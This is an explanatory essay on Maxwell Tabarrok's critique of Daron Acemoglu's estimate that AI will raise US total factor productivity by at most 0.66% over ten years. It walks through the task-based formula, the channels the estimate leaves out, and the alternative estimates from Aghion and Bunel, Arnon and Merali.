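# Maxwell Tabarrok's "Contra Acemoglu on AI" and the dispute over modest AI growth

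## How Acemoglu's paper arrives at 0.66 percent

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) estimated that artificial intelligence would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress on economics, history and technology, replied with an essay, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, which also appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay most likely dates from the middle of 2024, since Tabarrok quotes the 0.66% figure, which Acemoglu adopted in May of that year, and still calls the work a working paper, though a journal published it a few months later. Tabarrok ends by predicting that Acemoglu's forecasts of a small effect "will not hold up over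 the next 10 years".

Acemoglu wrote the paper to check whether evidence on individual jobs could support much larger estimates of AI's economic effects. In 2023, Goldman Sachs had predicted that over a decade AI would add 7% to world GDP and 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The McKinsey Global Institute had suggested that AI and other automation together could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to yearly GDP growth in rich countries.

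Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. If an accounting firm keeps the same staff and computers and completes 1% more audits of the same quality, its TFP has risen by 1%. If it completes more audits because it bought more computers, the part of the increase due to the extra computers doesn't count as TFP growth. GDP can therefore grow faster than TFP, so the same forecast can have a different headline number depending on which measure is used.

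### The task-based model and its four channels

Acemoglu uses a task-based model that he developed earlier with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the model, the economy combines many tasks to make a single final good, which stands for everything it produces. Either labour or capital (which includes software) does each task. Acemoglu orders the tasks by how well people do them compared with machines, with capital doing the tasks below a cut-off and people doing those above it. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

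AI can raise productivity in this economy through four channels:

- Extensive-margin automation moves the cut-off up, so that machines or software take over tasks that people used to do. A language model that sorts incoming documents in place of a clerk is an example.
- Task complementarity makes people more productive in tasks they still do. A programmer who gets ready-made subroutines from an AI tool has more time for the rest of the program and may become better at it.
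- Deepening of automation makes tasks already done by machines cheaper or better, as when AI improves an inventory system that already runs without staff.
- New tasks are products or kinds of work that did not exist before the technology. Tabarrok's example is programming, which arrived with the computer.

The 0.66% estimate includes gains from extensive-margin automation and task complementarity, but not from deepening of automation, new tasks, or faster scientific research. Acemoglu thinks faster research is unlikely to produce large-scale advances within ten years.

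### From savings in a task to productivity in the economy

Acemoglu uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 to go from single tasks to the whole economy. GDP is the sum of each task's price times its output. If AI slightly improves some tasks, the direct effect is that output in those tasks rises. The indirect effect is that prices then change, and workers and capital move between tasks in response.

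Acemoglu can leave the indirect effect out because of the assumption that markets are competitive. In such a market an hour of labour already adds the same value at the margin wherever people spend it, so moving an hour from one task to another gains almost nothing. Economists call a gain of this kind second-order: it shrinks with the square of the change. When the direct effect is of the order of one part in a hundred, the effect of reallocation is of the order of one part in ten thousand. Only the direct effect remains, and with labour and capital held fixed, any growth in GDP is growth in TFP:

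TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × cost saving in the task)

This is Hulten's theorem. "Cost saving" means the proportional fall in the cost of doing a task once AI is used, which for small changes is the same thing as getting proportionally more output from the same inputs. If bookkeeping made up 2% of GDP and AI cut its cost by 10%, TFP would rise by 0.2%. Since AI leaves many tasks untouched, the sum reduces to one multiplication:

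TFP gain = GDP share of tasks affected by AI × average cost saving in those tasks

The formula holds however firms carry out each task, and it applies equally whether a saving comes from replacing a worker or from helping one. This is useful to Acemoglu because the available data do not separate the two. But Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, so a forecaster who expects AI to transform a large part of the economy could not rely on it without corrections.

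### The four inputs

Acemoglu builds the GDP share from two numbers and the cost saving from two more.

The share starts with exposed tasks, which AI is judged technically able to do or substantially help with. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 rate the 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and checked its ratings against those of human coders. They considered what language models could do at the time, both alone and with further software built around them. Acemoglu uses the broader measure, which includes that software, in a version that grades how much of each task AI could perform as none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Tasks graded at half or less count as zero. Acemoglu then groups the remaining tasks into occupations and weights each occupation by its share of the US wage bill. The result is 20%, which he treats as the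 exposed share of GDP.

The second number is the profitable share, the fraction of exposed tasks in which using AI would be profitable within the forecast period. It is needed because AI may be able to do a task without being worth buying for it. Acemoglu relies on Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Their base estimates imply that firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed vision tasks within ten years. Acemoglu applies the 23% to every exposed task, including writing, programming and customer service. He concedes in a footnote that this is "not an innocuous step" and that he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI. This is the weakest step in the calculation, because a camera system that inspects one factory's products needs its own equipment and training, whereas a firm can give a general chatbot to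 its whole staff by buying subscriptions. The vision study provides no evidence on how often those subscriptions would be profitable.

For the saving in labour costs Acemoglu turns to three experiments with workers.

Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster than those without it.

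Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) recruited people from a range of white-collar occupations and gave them 20- to 30-minute writing tasks, such as press releases and short reports. Participants who could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, took about 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) studied a customer service company that gave an AI assistant to some of its agents but not others. Agents with the assistant resolved customers' problems about 14% faster on average. Customers rated the quality slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best fifth of agents did not improve. In all three experiments, most of the gain went to people who had been performing less well.

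Acemoglu sets quality aside, treats the gain in speed as a saving in labour cost, and averages the writing and customer service results to get (40% + 14%) / 2 = 27%. He leaves the programming result out of the baseline because Copilot had trained extensively on exactly that sort of problem and he doubts that other occupations offer an equivalent. Tabarrok's *Contra Acemoglu on AI* slightly misdescribes the saving as an average of about 30% across all three experiments. As a rough check, Acemoglu notes that industrial robots save about 30% of labour costs, according to expert reports.

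An average of two results as far apart as 40% and 14% is a weak basis for a national forecast. Using only the 14% from customer service would halve the final estimate, and using only the 40% from writing would raise it by about half.

The last input converts a saving in labour cost into a saving in total cost. Firms also pay for buildings, equipment and software, and AI did not make these cheaper in the experiments. In the industries with exposed tasks, labour accounts for 53.5% of value added, so the average overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%.

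The whole estimate is then:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of GDP and make that part 14.4% cheaper to produce, which would raise TFP by 0.66% over the decade. He gives the yearly equivalent as about 0.064 percentage points, and Tabarrok repeats that figure, although a tenth of 0.66 is 0.066. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts average US productivity growth since 1947 at about 2% a year, presumably measured as output per hour rather than TFP.

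### Why the first draft had 0.71%

Acemoglu's first draft, from April 2024, gave an upper limit of 0.71%. He lowered it to 0.66% in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in May and kept that figure in the version published in *Economic Policy*. The change most likely came from the labour share. The published calculation uses 0.535, an average that gives more weight to industries with many exposed tasks. With the ordinary average across the economy, which Acemoglu reports as 0.576, the formula gives almost 0.72%, very near the April figure. If this is right, the revision refined the accounting and did not reflect a new view of what AI can do.

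### Acemoglu's own variants

Acemoglu reruns the formula with other inputs. The table shows what changes in each case.

| Variant | Changed input | TFP gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | None | 0.66% |
| Programming experiment included | Labour cost saving rises from 27% to 36% | 0.89% |
| Computing costs fall quickly | Profitable share rises from 23% to as much as 30% | About 0.9% |
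| Hard-to-learn tasks treated separately | Labour cost saving falls to 7% in about a quarter of affected tasks | 0.53% |

The variant with cheaper computing uses a scenario from Svanberg and colleagues in which the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, a rate Acemoglu considers aggressive. Even if chips became cheaper that quickly, a firm would still have to pay for programming and data. Acemoglu changes one input at a time, but the formula multiplies its inputs, so changes to several of them compound. A profitable share of 30% combined with the programming result would give about 1.2%, which is nearly double the baseline but still small for a decade.

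The variant that lowers the estimate depends on a distinction between tasks that are easy for AI to learn and tasks that are hard for it to learn, regardless of how easy people find them. In Acemoglu's sense, a task is easy to learn if there is a reliable way to observe whether the result is good and a simple link between actions and results. Examples are boiling an egg and writing a standard subroutine, which either runs or crashes. A task is hard to learn if success depends on many details of the situation or if nobody can readily say what counted as success. Acemoglu's example is finding the cause of a persistent cough. With no clear record of which diagnoses were right, an AI system has to learn from what doctors usually do, and it will tend to end up about as good as the average doctor.

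To divide the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard, Acemoglu and a research assistant first sorted the verbs in the task descriptions ("compute" and "transcribe" as easy, "diagnose" and "advise" as hard) and broader categories of work. They also classified 500 tasks by hand. An algorithm trained on those judgements classified the remaining tasks. It gave "maintaining equipment service records" a 98% chance of being easy, and interviewing credit card applicants less than 10%. Weighted by wages, 72.6% of exposed tasks were classified as easy.

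No experiment had measured savings in hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed savings of 7%, half of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer service. After conversion to total cost, the savings are 14.4% on easy tasks (3.3% of GDP) and 3.7% on hard ones (1.3% of GDP), which yields 0.53%. Acemoglu prefers this figure to 0.66%, but it has less evidence behind it, since the 7% is a guess and the line between easy and hard depends on hand-sorted lists. Acemoglu mentions one doubtful case, in which the algorithm rated writing reports or papers on climate research as more likely easy than hard only because "writing" counts as an easy verb.

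GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also encourages investment. If the capital stock grows in proportion to output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. With a capital share of 0.43, the multiplier is about 1.75, so a TFP gain of 0.53% becomes a GDP gain of 0.93%, and 0.66% becomes 1.16%. Acemoglu also uses a fuller model in which firms invest as they did during earlier waves of automation. It gives a GDP gain of 1.4% with the hard tasks separated and 1.56% without. Both figures assume that all the investment happens within ten years and that capital does not become more expensive as firms demand more of it. Acemoglu adds that the extra GDP in the fuller model does not make people better off, because households consume less to fund the additional investment.

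### In what sense 0.66% is an upper bound

Acemoglu writes that it is "impossible to have accurate estimates" of either the affected share of GDP or the average saving, and that readers should take the results as suggestive. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Tabarrok calls multiplying these two inputs a good starting point and an improvement on forecasts made by feel.

Acemoglu nevertheless describes 0.66% as a likely upper bound, for three reasons. The first is slow adoption. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small and medium-sized firms, which do much of the exposed work, seemed unlikely to catch up quickly. The second is the cost of reorganising a business around a new technology. Earlier research on digital technologies found that productivity gains follow a J-shaped path, with little gain at first, and one study estimated that this flat stretch lasts 20 years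 or more. The third is that the experiments tested easy tasks, so their results overstate the savings in hard ones. Only this third reason enters the calculation, in the 0.53% variant.

The adoption figure Acemoglu used predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022 and by his own account had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. Individual use differs from business investment, but a survey taken before such a product existed is weak evidence of how fast firms would adopt one. The argument from reorganisation is stronger, because it concerns how companies change and does not depend on which AI tools they had in 2019.

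"Upper bound" is also a loose term, because two of Acemoglu's own variants exceed the number. It expresses a judgement that the inputs are more likely too high than too low. All three reasons concern the tasks and savings already in the formula. They put no limit on the effects of deepening of automation, new tasks or faster research, which the formula counts as zero.

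## The channels the estimate leaves out

Tabarrok mainly objects to setting these channels to zero. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he writes that the "chief sin" of Acemoglu's paper is to dismiss deepening of automation and new tasks without good arguments or evidence, and that it dismisses faster science in a single sentence. Acemoglu gives a reason for each exclusion, but some reasons are much better than others.

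### Deepening of automation

Tabarrok gives two examples of deepening: an algorithm that improves Google's search results on the same computers, and image-recognition software that replaces expensive quality-control machinery. He points out that deepening always raises wages in Acemoglu's model. It takes no tasks from workers, and because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, cheaper machine output makes the work people still do more valuable. Extensive-margin automation can lower wages because it takes tasks away from people.

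Tabarrok uses the second industrial revolution of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to show how much deepening can matter. He argues that electricity, machine tools and Bessemer steel mostly improved processes that machines already carried out, and that they gave the United States its fastest growth ever. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests. Electric motors did replace steam engines in factories that already had machines, but the Bessemer process also replaced skilled workers who stirred molten iron by hand, which is extensive-margin automation. Electric lighting and the telephone were new products. Tabarrok doesn't estimate how much growth came from each source. Factories also took decades to reorganise around electric motors, the kind of delay Acemoglu expects with AI.

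Acemoglu leaves out deepening because, he argues, AI affects different tasks from those that robots, advanced manufacturing equipment and earlier software took over. Tabarrok says this one sentence is Acemoglu's only justification, but Acemoglu added a supporting footnote in the May draft. It cites Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings supply the 20% exposed share, as finding that exposure to AI is negatively correlated with exposure to robots and with routine manual work. Tabarrok uses the 0.66% figure from the May draft, so he most likely had access to the footnote. However, his quotation differs slightly from the published wording, so he may have copied the sentence from the April version.

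The footnote does little to help Acemoglu's case. The O*NET database, which Eloundou and colleagues used, describes what people do at work. If a bank's software screens card payments without human help, that task appears in nobody's job description, so the exposure ratings can't show whether AI would improve it. The negative correlation suggests that language models are of little use to people whose jobs robots can do, but it doesn't show whether AI can make the robots better.

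Acemoglu's reason also applies to only part of the technology. He refers to tasks affected by "(generative) AI", which produces text, images and similar material, but elsewhere he says that his numbers apply to all of AI. Tabarrok notices this shift and argues that chatbots are just one use of the transformer, a type of neural network that engineers also use in robots, self-driving cars and credit card fraud detection. Fraud detection is his best example of deepening, since software was doing that job long before transformers existed. A self-driving car that replaces a taxi driver is extensive-margin automation instead. Acemoglu's own example of deepening is generative AI improving an IT security task that software already handles, so he accepts that generative AI can also work through this channel.

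The formula itself could have covered deepening, because a cheaper machine-run task is still a cost saving. In Acemoglu's model machines do every task that people don't, so capital's 43% share of income is also the share of GDP that comes from machine-run tasks. Two illustrations, with savings chosen only to show the scale, are:

0.43 × 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002

0.43 × 0.50 × 0.10 ≈ 0.022

If AI cut costs by 5% in a tenth of machine-run tasks, TFP would rise by about 0.2%, or almost a third of the baseline estimate. If AI cut costs by 10% in half of them, TFP would rise by about 2.2%, bringing the total to more than four times the baseline. Much of capital's income comes from buildings and land, which AI is unlikely to make much cheaper soon, so 2.2% seems optimistic for one decade. Even a 2.2% gain would add only about 0.2 percentage points a year, far below the 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs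 predicted. Tabarrok is right that Acemoglu had no good reason to count deepening as zero, but the "huge growth effects" he has in mind would require larger savings than any he documents.

### New tasks and new goods

Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more than savings in existing tasks, especially if they improve the whole production process. Tabarrok quotes this admission and finds it strange that Acemoglu then leaves new tasks out, because Acemoglu had studied their effect on growth in an earlier paper with the same model. Tabarrok reports only one part of Acemoglu's defence, the remark that some new tasks may be manipulative and so do society less good.

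The paper gives three other reasons, which Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, quoted in a critical post on the blog Marginal Revolution in April 2024. Acemoglu writes that new tasks are much harder to measure, and that the studies he uses for exposure and profitability don't cover them. He also believes the technology industry is concentrating on automation and on making money online through search and advertising. Finally, he thinks more beneficial uses of AI may need new institutions, policies and regulations.

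It is reasonable to leave a gain out of an estimate because it is hard to measure, but that doesn't justify calling the estimate an upper bound. Acemoglu's view of the industry's priorities would justify it if he is right, but every work he cites in support is his own, alone or with co-authors. He also seems to assume that new tasks appear only when companies aim for them. But programming became an occupation because people had built computers to do calculations, and nobody had to aim to create programming jobs. The argument about institutions is somewhat persuasive over ten years, since laws change slowly, but it is more relevant to whether new tasks will benefit society than to how much they will add to TFP.

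In another footnote, Acemoglu explains that new tasks in his model also stand for the gains from reorganising production. His estimate therefore leaves out those gains, though he treats the slowness and cost of reorganisation as a reason to think 0.66% is too high. The omission makes little difference to his forecast if most of the gains come after ten years, as the J-shaped path suggests, but it could matter a lot if firms reorganise faster.

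Acemoglu does estimate the harm from bad new tasks, such as making deepfakes, misleading advertisements and addictive social media, or attacking computer systems. He starts from a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) of how much people value Instagram and TikTok. Participants would pay to use the apps as long as other people were using them, but would have preferred that nobody used them. From these results, Acemoglu calculates that such a product can raise revenue by about $53 per user per month while doing about $19 worth of harm, or 36% of the revenue.

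He then estimates how much of the economy such activities might make up, counting social media revenue and spending on the arms race between attackers and defenders in IT security. In his example, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% but lowers welfare by the equivalent of a 0.72% loss of consumption.

Tabarrok objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones. Cowen makes a similar point about the image generator Midjourney, which he uses for fun and not because of pressure from his friends. Both are right that one study of two social media apps is little evidence about AI in general. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet isn't in the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found, though job applicants who send AI-written letters because everyone else does might be.

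Tabarrok goes further and sees the calculation as part of a pattern of motivated reasoning. But Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative, and it can't have biased his 0.66% figure because he adds neither the gain nor the loss to it. A different problem for Acemoglu is that the 2% rise in GDP in his own example is larger than the 1.16% that follows from his baseline, so new tasks there add more to measured output than everything he counted.

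Cowen's broader complaint is that the core model contains only one good. AI can make existing output cheaper there, but it can't give consumers anything new to buy. Cowen compares AI with international trade, which brings a country goods it did not have before. Until a good exists, its price is in effect infinite, so its arrival can be worth much more than a small saving on an old product, unless close substitutes were already on sale. His example of a new good is Character.ai, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Hulten's theorem can't include such a product because it weights each saving by the task's existing share of GDP, and a product nobody sells yet has a share of zero.

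But much of the value of a new good may not appear in TFP. If someone would pay $100 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20, GDP includes the $20 but not the other $80. Cowen himself says that TFP is an incomplete measure of welfare, because welfare depends on everything buyers and sellers gain from trading. So his point about new goods is better evidence that Acemoglu understates the benefit to consumers than that the TFP forecast is too low.

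Cowen also expects AI to raise productivity by driving the least productive firms out of business, as trade does, and notes that Acemoglu never considers this. In the competitive markets that Hulten's theorem assumes, moving workers from a weak firm to a strong one gains almost nothing. Real markets don't fully meet that assumption, so the gain could be substantial. But AI could instead help weaker firms survive. In the experiments that Acemoglu uses, most of the gain went to the weaker performers, and the same might be true of firms.

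Cowen remarks in passing, without calculating an alternative, that a rise of 0.71 percentage points would be plausible. He apparently means each year, which would be ten times the rate in Acemoglu's first draft. He also doubts that the model could reproduce how much TFP growth has varied in the past. If it can't, it is a poor guide to whether a boom is coming.

### Faster science

Acemoglu mentions AI's advances in protein folding and in finding new crystal structures, then sets science aside because he doubts that large-scale breakthroughs will come within ten years. Tabarrok thinks science is probably the channel with the largest potential effect. Research results can feed back into more research, and he believes this loop could quickly lead to a "singularity", meaning growth that accelerates without any obvious limit. He also makes the milder claim that productivity growth could double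 if more fields came to rely on heavy computing.

The milder claim closely matches a result that Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) reported in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. In their model, new ideas come from researchers, from capital such as computers and laboratory equipment, and from ideas that people already have. In the long run, the stock of ideas grows at this rate:

growth rate of ideas = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

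Here n is the population growth rate. β measures how strongly the output of new ideas responds to more capital, γ to more researchers, and θ to a larger stock of ideas. Suppose θ is 0.5 and research comes to depend more on computers and less on people, so that β rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and γ falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The top of the fraction stays at 0.45 while the bottom falls from 0.45 to 0.35, and long-run growth rises by 29%. Growth rises because investment can make capital grow faster than the population, whereas the number of researchers can grow only about as fast as the population. More computers produce more ideas, which raise output and so help pay for more computers.

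To find out how large the shift might be, Besiroglu and colleagues collected data on 151 models built with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and estimated what drove progress in two computer vision tasks. They concluded that firms doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US research in science and engineering. If the whole US research sector adopted deep learning, productivity would grow at 1.7 to 2 times its average rate over the previous 70 years.

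Tabarrok's claim is based on a real study, but the study doesn't contradict Acemoglu. The near-doubling describes long-run growth, after research has changed and investment has caught up, with no estimate of when that would happen. The estimate also extrapolates from a field where experiments are run on computers. A new battery or drug needs physical tests, which extra computing power shortens much less.

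Even so, the possible effect is large compared with Acemoglu's estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues put recent US productivity growth at 0.8% a year. Doubling it would add 0.8 percentage points a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's 0.064. Even a tenth of that increase, averaged over the decade, would exceed his whole estimate.

AI was already contributing to research before Acemoglu wrote his paper. Besiroglu and colleagues list its uses in predicting how proteins fold, laying out computer chips, controlling nuclear fusion, discovering algorithms, and finding new insights in pure mathematics.

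Results like these may not raise TFP soon. An insight in pure mathematics doesn't lower any firm's costs when it appears, and may never. Knowing how a protein folds can help researchers find a medicine, but the medicine then needs years of trials before anyone can sell it. Acemoglu could therefore be right about productivity over his ten years even if he is wrong about the pace of science.

The delay is much shorter for software, since a better algorithm can reach every user of a program with the next update. Cowen asks whether better software engineering counts as "new science", and expects a lot of it within ten years. Acemoglu doesn't say whether he would count it. Cowen adds that if large gains arrive in years 10 to 15, the paper will have misled its readers even if its wording was literally correct. That is a fair warning to anyone who uses the 0.66% to judge AI's eventual importance,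 but it gives no reason to expect a higher figure within the decade.

### The estimate and its title

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to Tabarrok that Acemoglu's paper has a common fault, a mismatch between model and concept. An economist sets out to study something broad, models one narrow version of it, and presents results that hold only for that version as conclusions about the whole. The commenter accepts that every model has to narrow its subject, and considers automation a reasonable choice for Acemoglu, whose research centres on it, but objects that he doesn't acknowledge what his model leaves out.

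This is a little unfair, because Acemoglu lists all four channels in his introduction, says which two he will focus on, and explains why he leaves out science. He is less careful in the abstract, where he puts the TFP gain at "no more than" 0.66%, provided AI works through cost savings in particular tasks. Deepening of automation also saves costs that way, but the 0.66% doesn't include it.

Tabarrok writes that the paper would be "pretty good" under the title "Cost Savings From Extensive-Margin AI Automation". His title is slightly too narrow, since the estimate also covers AI that helps people with tasks they still do, but his criticism is sound. The omissions don't make the multiplication wrong, but they mean that 0.66% estimates only what firms would save over ten years by using AI in work that people do now. Acemoglu should not have presented the figure as a limit on AI's whole effect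 on productivity, because he had no evidence that the other channels would add nothing, and he conceded that new tasks might add more than the savings he counted.

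## What happens when the inputs change

Tabarrok's second objection concerns the numbers Acemoglu did put into the formula. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he finds it "pretty strange" to assume that exposure ratings and worker experiments based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 will hold for ten years. He asks how many 2018 lists of work exposed to AI would have included graphic design and creative writing, which were near the top a few years later. He also expected heavy investment to keep moving models along the scaling laws, the regular patterns by which language models improve when trained with more computing power and data.

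Acemoglu told MIT that it is "completely fine" to argue that his numbers for the included effects are too modest. Some of his evidence was even older than Tabarrok suggests. According to Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the assistant in the customer service study used a GPT model from 2020 or 2021.

### Ten times the estimate from the same formula

Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France kept Acemoglu's formula and replaced his inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, calculated:

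0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

That is a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the two sets of inputs side by side and lets readers try their own. It also includes scenarios by Anton Korinek and colleagues, who define the inputs slightly differently. The table below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and changes one input at a time, first to Aghion and Bunel's value and then to the highest possible value.

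| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain with their value | TFP gain with 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Labour share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are larger than Acemoglu's by a factor of 3.0 for exposure, 2.2 for the profitable share, 1.5 for the cost saving and 1.07 for the labour share. Since these factors multiply, their contributions to the gap add up only in logs. On that scale, exposure explains 47% of the gap, the profitable share 33%, the cost saving 17% and the labour share 3%. About four fifths of the disagreement is therefore over how much of the economy AI will affect, which depends on exposure and the profitable share.

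The higher exposure figure comes from a choice between studies rather than a forecast of better AI. Studies that rate tasks put exposure at about 19% or 20%, while one that rates the abilities each occupation requires put it at 60% for the United States, and Aghion and Bunel chose the 60%. Tavares's International Monetary Fund presentation, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, also gives 60% as the share of workers in advanced economies who are in high-exposure occupations. Its diagram divides high from low exposure at the median of a 2021 index, which predates ChatGPT.

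A share of workers in certain occupations is a poor substitute for a share of GDP because it counts all of a person's work as exposed even if AI could do only part of it. If AI could do half of the work in those occupations and none elsewhere, exposure would be 30% and Aghion and Bunel's total would fall to 3.4%.

They have a better case on the profitable share. Acemoglu uses 23% as a ten-year figure, but they point out that it reflects what computer vision cost at the time of the study. Keeping it for a decade means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. They use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which would make about half of exposed vision tasks profitable within ten years. A fall of 50% a year would raise the share to about 80%. These figures still come from computer vision, and a firm's other costs may fall more slowly than its computing costs, but the profitable share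 is much more likely to rise over ten years than to stay the same.

Their 40% cost saving is the average of all three experiments, including the programming one that Acemoglu left out. They also raised the customer service result from 14% to 25%, because agents gained more after a few months with the assistant. They had no new evidence on the labour share, so they kept Acemoglu's value, apparently from his first draft.

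Aghion and Bunel treat their estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year as uncertain. The lowest and highest inputs they consider plausible give a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points. As a separate check, they note that productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the American digital boom around 2000. Their estimate looks reasonable beside these figures, but the comparison is weak support because it assumes that AI will produce a boom. Both booms also included gains from new products and reorganised firms, which the formula leaves out.

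As the last column of the table shows, Tabarrok can get only so much extra growth from changing any single input. If AI made labour free in the tasks it affects, TFP would rise by only about 2.5%, because those tasks are 4.6% of GDP and labour is 53.5% of their cost. This assumes that the amount of work done in those tasks wouldn't increase once it became cheaper. Tabarrok's objection is stronger when several inputs rise together, as they probably would, because a better model can do more tasks and save more time in each, and the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall.

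### A different reading of the exposure ratings

Another reason to raise Acemoglu's exposed share doesn't depend on forecasting any progress. Arnon used the same ratings and calculated an exposed share of 40% in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written in 2025 for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

The ratings sort tasks into five categories, according to whether AI could do none of the task, up to 50%, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, or all of it. Eloundou and colleagues gave these categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. As Arnon explains, Acemoglu took the scores to be percentages of the task, so he excluded the middle category as work that AI could only half do. His 20% covers only tasks of which AI could do at least 90%. Arnon includes the middle category with a weight of 70%, the midpoint of its range,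 and raises the weight of the 90% to 99% category from 75% to 95%.

Arnon's reading follows the original definitions and would by itself double Acemoglu's estimate to 1.3%. It is a stronger argument against the 20% figure than Tabarrok's remark about 2018, because it concerns what the raters thought AI could do when Acemoglu wrote.

Arnon starts with the same 23% profitable share, so AI initially affects just under 10% of GDP. He lets the affected part grow to about 15% over two decades and assumes labour cost savings rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. He then multiplies the result by an adoption rate based on how quickly people took up personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. In the first decade after each of these technologies reached the mass market, 40% to 50% of workers began using it.

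With that timeline, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. It raises the level of TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055. Slow adoption thus offsets much of the increase in the other inputs during the first decade.

The timeline is an improvement on a single ten-year total, although the historical data mostly record whether people used a technology at all, not how much of their work they did with it. The 25% saving is less solid, because some of the results from the seven studies behind it are not savings in the cost of doing a task. One study found that help with writing a résumé made applicants 8% more likely to be hired, and another found that AI interviews raised staff retention by 18%.

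### Time saved, productivity gained and cost saved

Even studies of speed can report the same result in different ways. If a task takes 45 minutes instead of 60, the worker saves 25% of the time and gets 33% more done per hour. In general, when a worker saves a share s of the time:

productivity gain = s / (1 − s)

If the hourly wage stays the same, the task's labour cost falls by s, which is 25% in this example. The formula uses this cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%, rather than the productivity gain, which has no upper limit.

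The difference hardly matters for small effects. Acemoglu averages a 40% saving in writing time with a 14% rise in the rate at which agents resolved problems. That rise is equivalent to saving about 12% of the time, so averaging the two time savings gives 26% instead of 27%. For large effects, the choice can change the forecast completely. It does so in the work of Ali Merali, a Yale economist who tried to measure the progress that Tabarrok says Acemoglu ignores.

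In the first experiment, 300 professional translators worked with one of 13 language models or with none. Access to a model cut the average task time from about ten minutes to seven, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut it by a further 12.3%. Merali used this pattern to estimate the results of the writing and customer service experiments with the models expected in 2030, and raised Acemoglu's 27% to 61%. Merali also set the profitable share at about 100%, since running the models for the whole experiment had cost less than a dollar. The formula then gave a productivity gain of 6.9% over ten years.

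Most of that increase comes from the profitable share. If that share stays at 23%, Merali's other inputs give only 1.6%. A language model's running cost is tiny compared with a translator's wage, which is good evidence that 23% is too low for chatbots. But a firm may also have to connect the model to its records, train staff and check the results. A profitable share of 100% means every firm uses AI for every exposed task within the decade.

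Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising financial reports and evaluating contracts. Participants with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses, which means they took about 45% less time. Each additional year of model progress cut task time by another 8%. The benefit was much smaller in tasks that required several steps with other software, though participants had only a basic chatbot.

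Merali extended the 8% trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, and calculated a productivity gain of 175%:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

This is the source of the paper's forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in ten years. But the calculation uses the 175% increase in speed where the formula requires a cost saving. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the time, and using 64% instead lowers the result to 7.2%. Restoring the 23% profitable share as well lowers it to 1.7%.

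The experiment is still useful for testing Tabarrok's objection. If the 8% trend continued for the full ten years, workers would save 76% of the time in affected tasks. With Acemoglu's other inputs, that would raise TFP by about 1.9%, nearly three times his baseline. The trend may not continue that long, and it comes from tasks of an hour or less. But Acemoglu had no evidence for assuming a trend of zero.

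Firms may gain more from the strongest models by letting them do a task alone, which none of Acemoglu's three experiments tested. In Merali's study, expert graders gave the best models more than 6 points out of 7 when the models worked alone. People who used a model scored about 4.3 whichever one they had, so those with the best models made the output worse.

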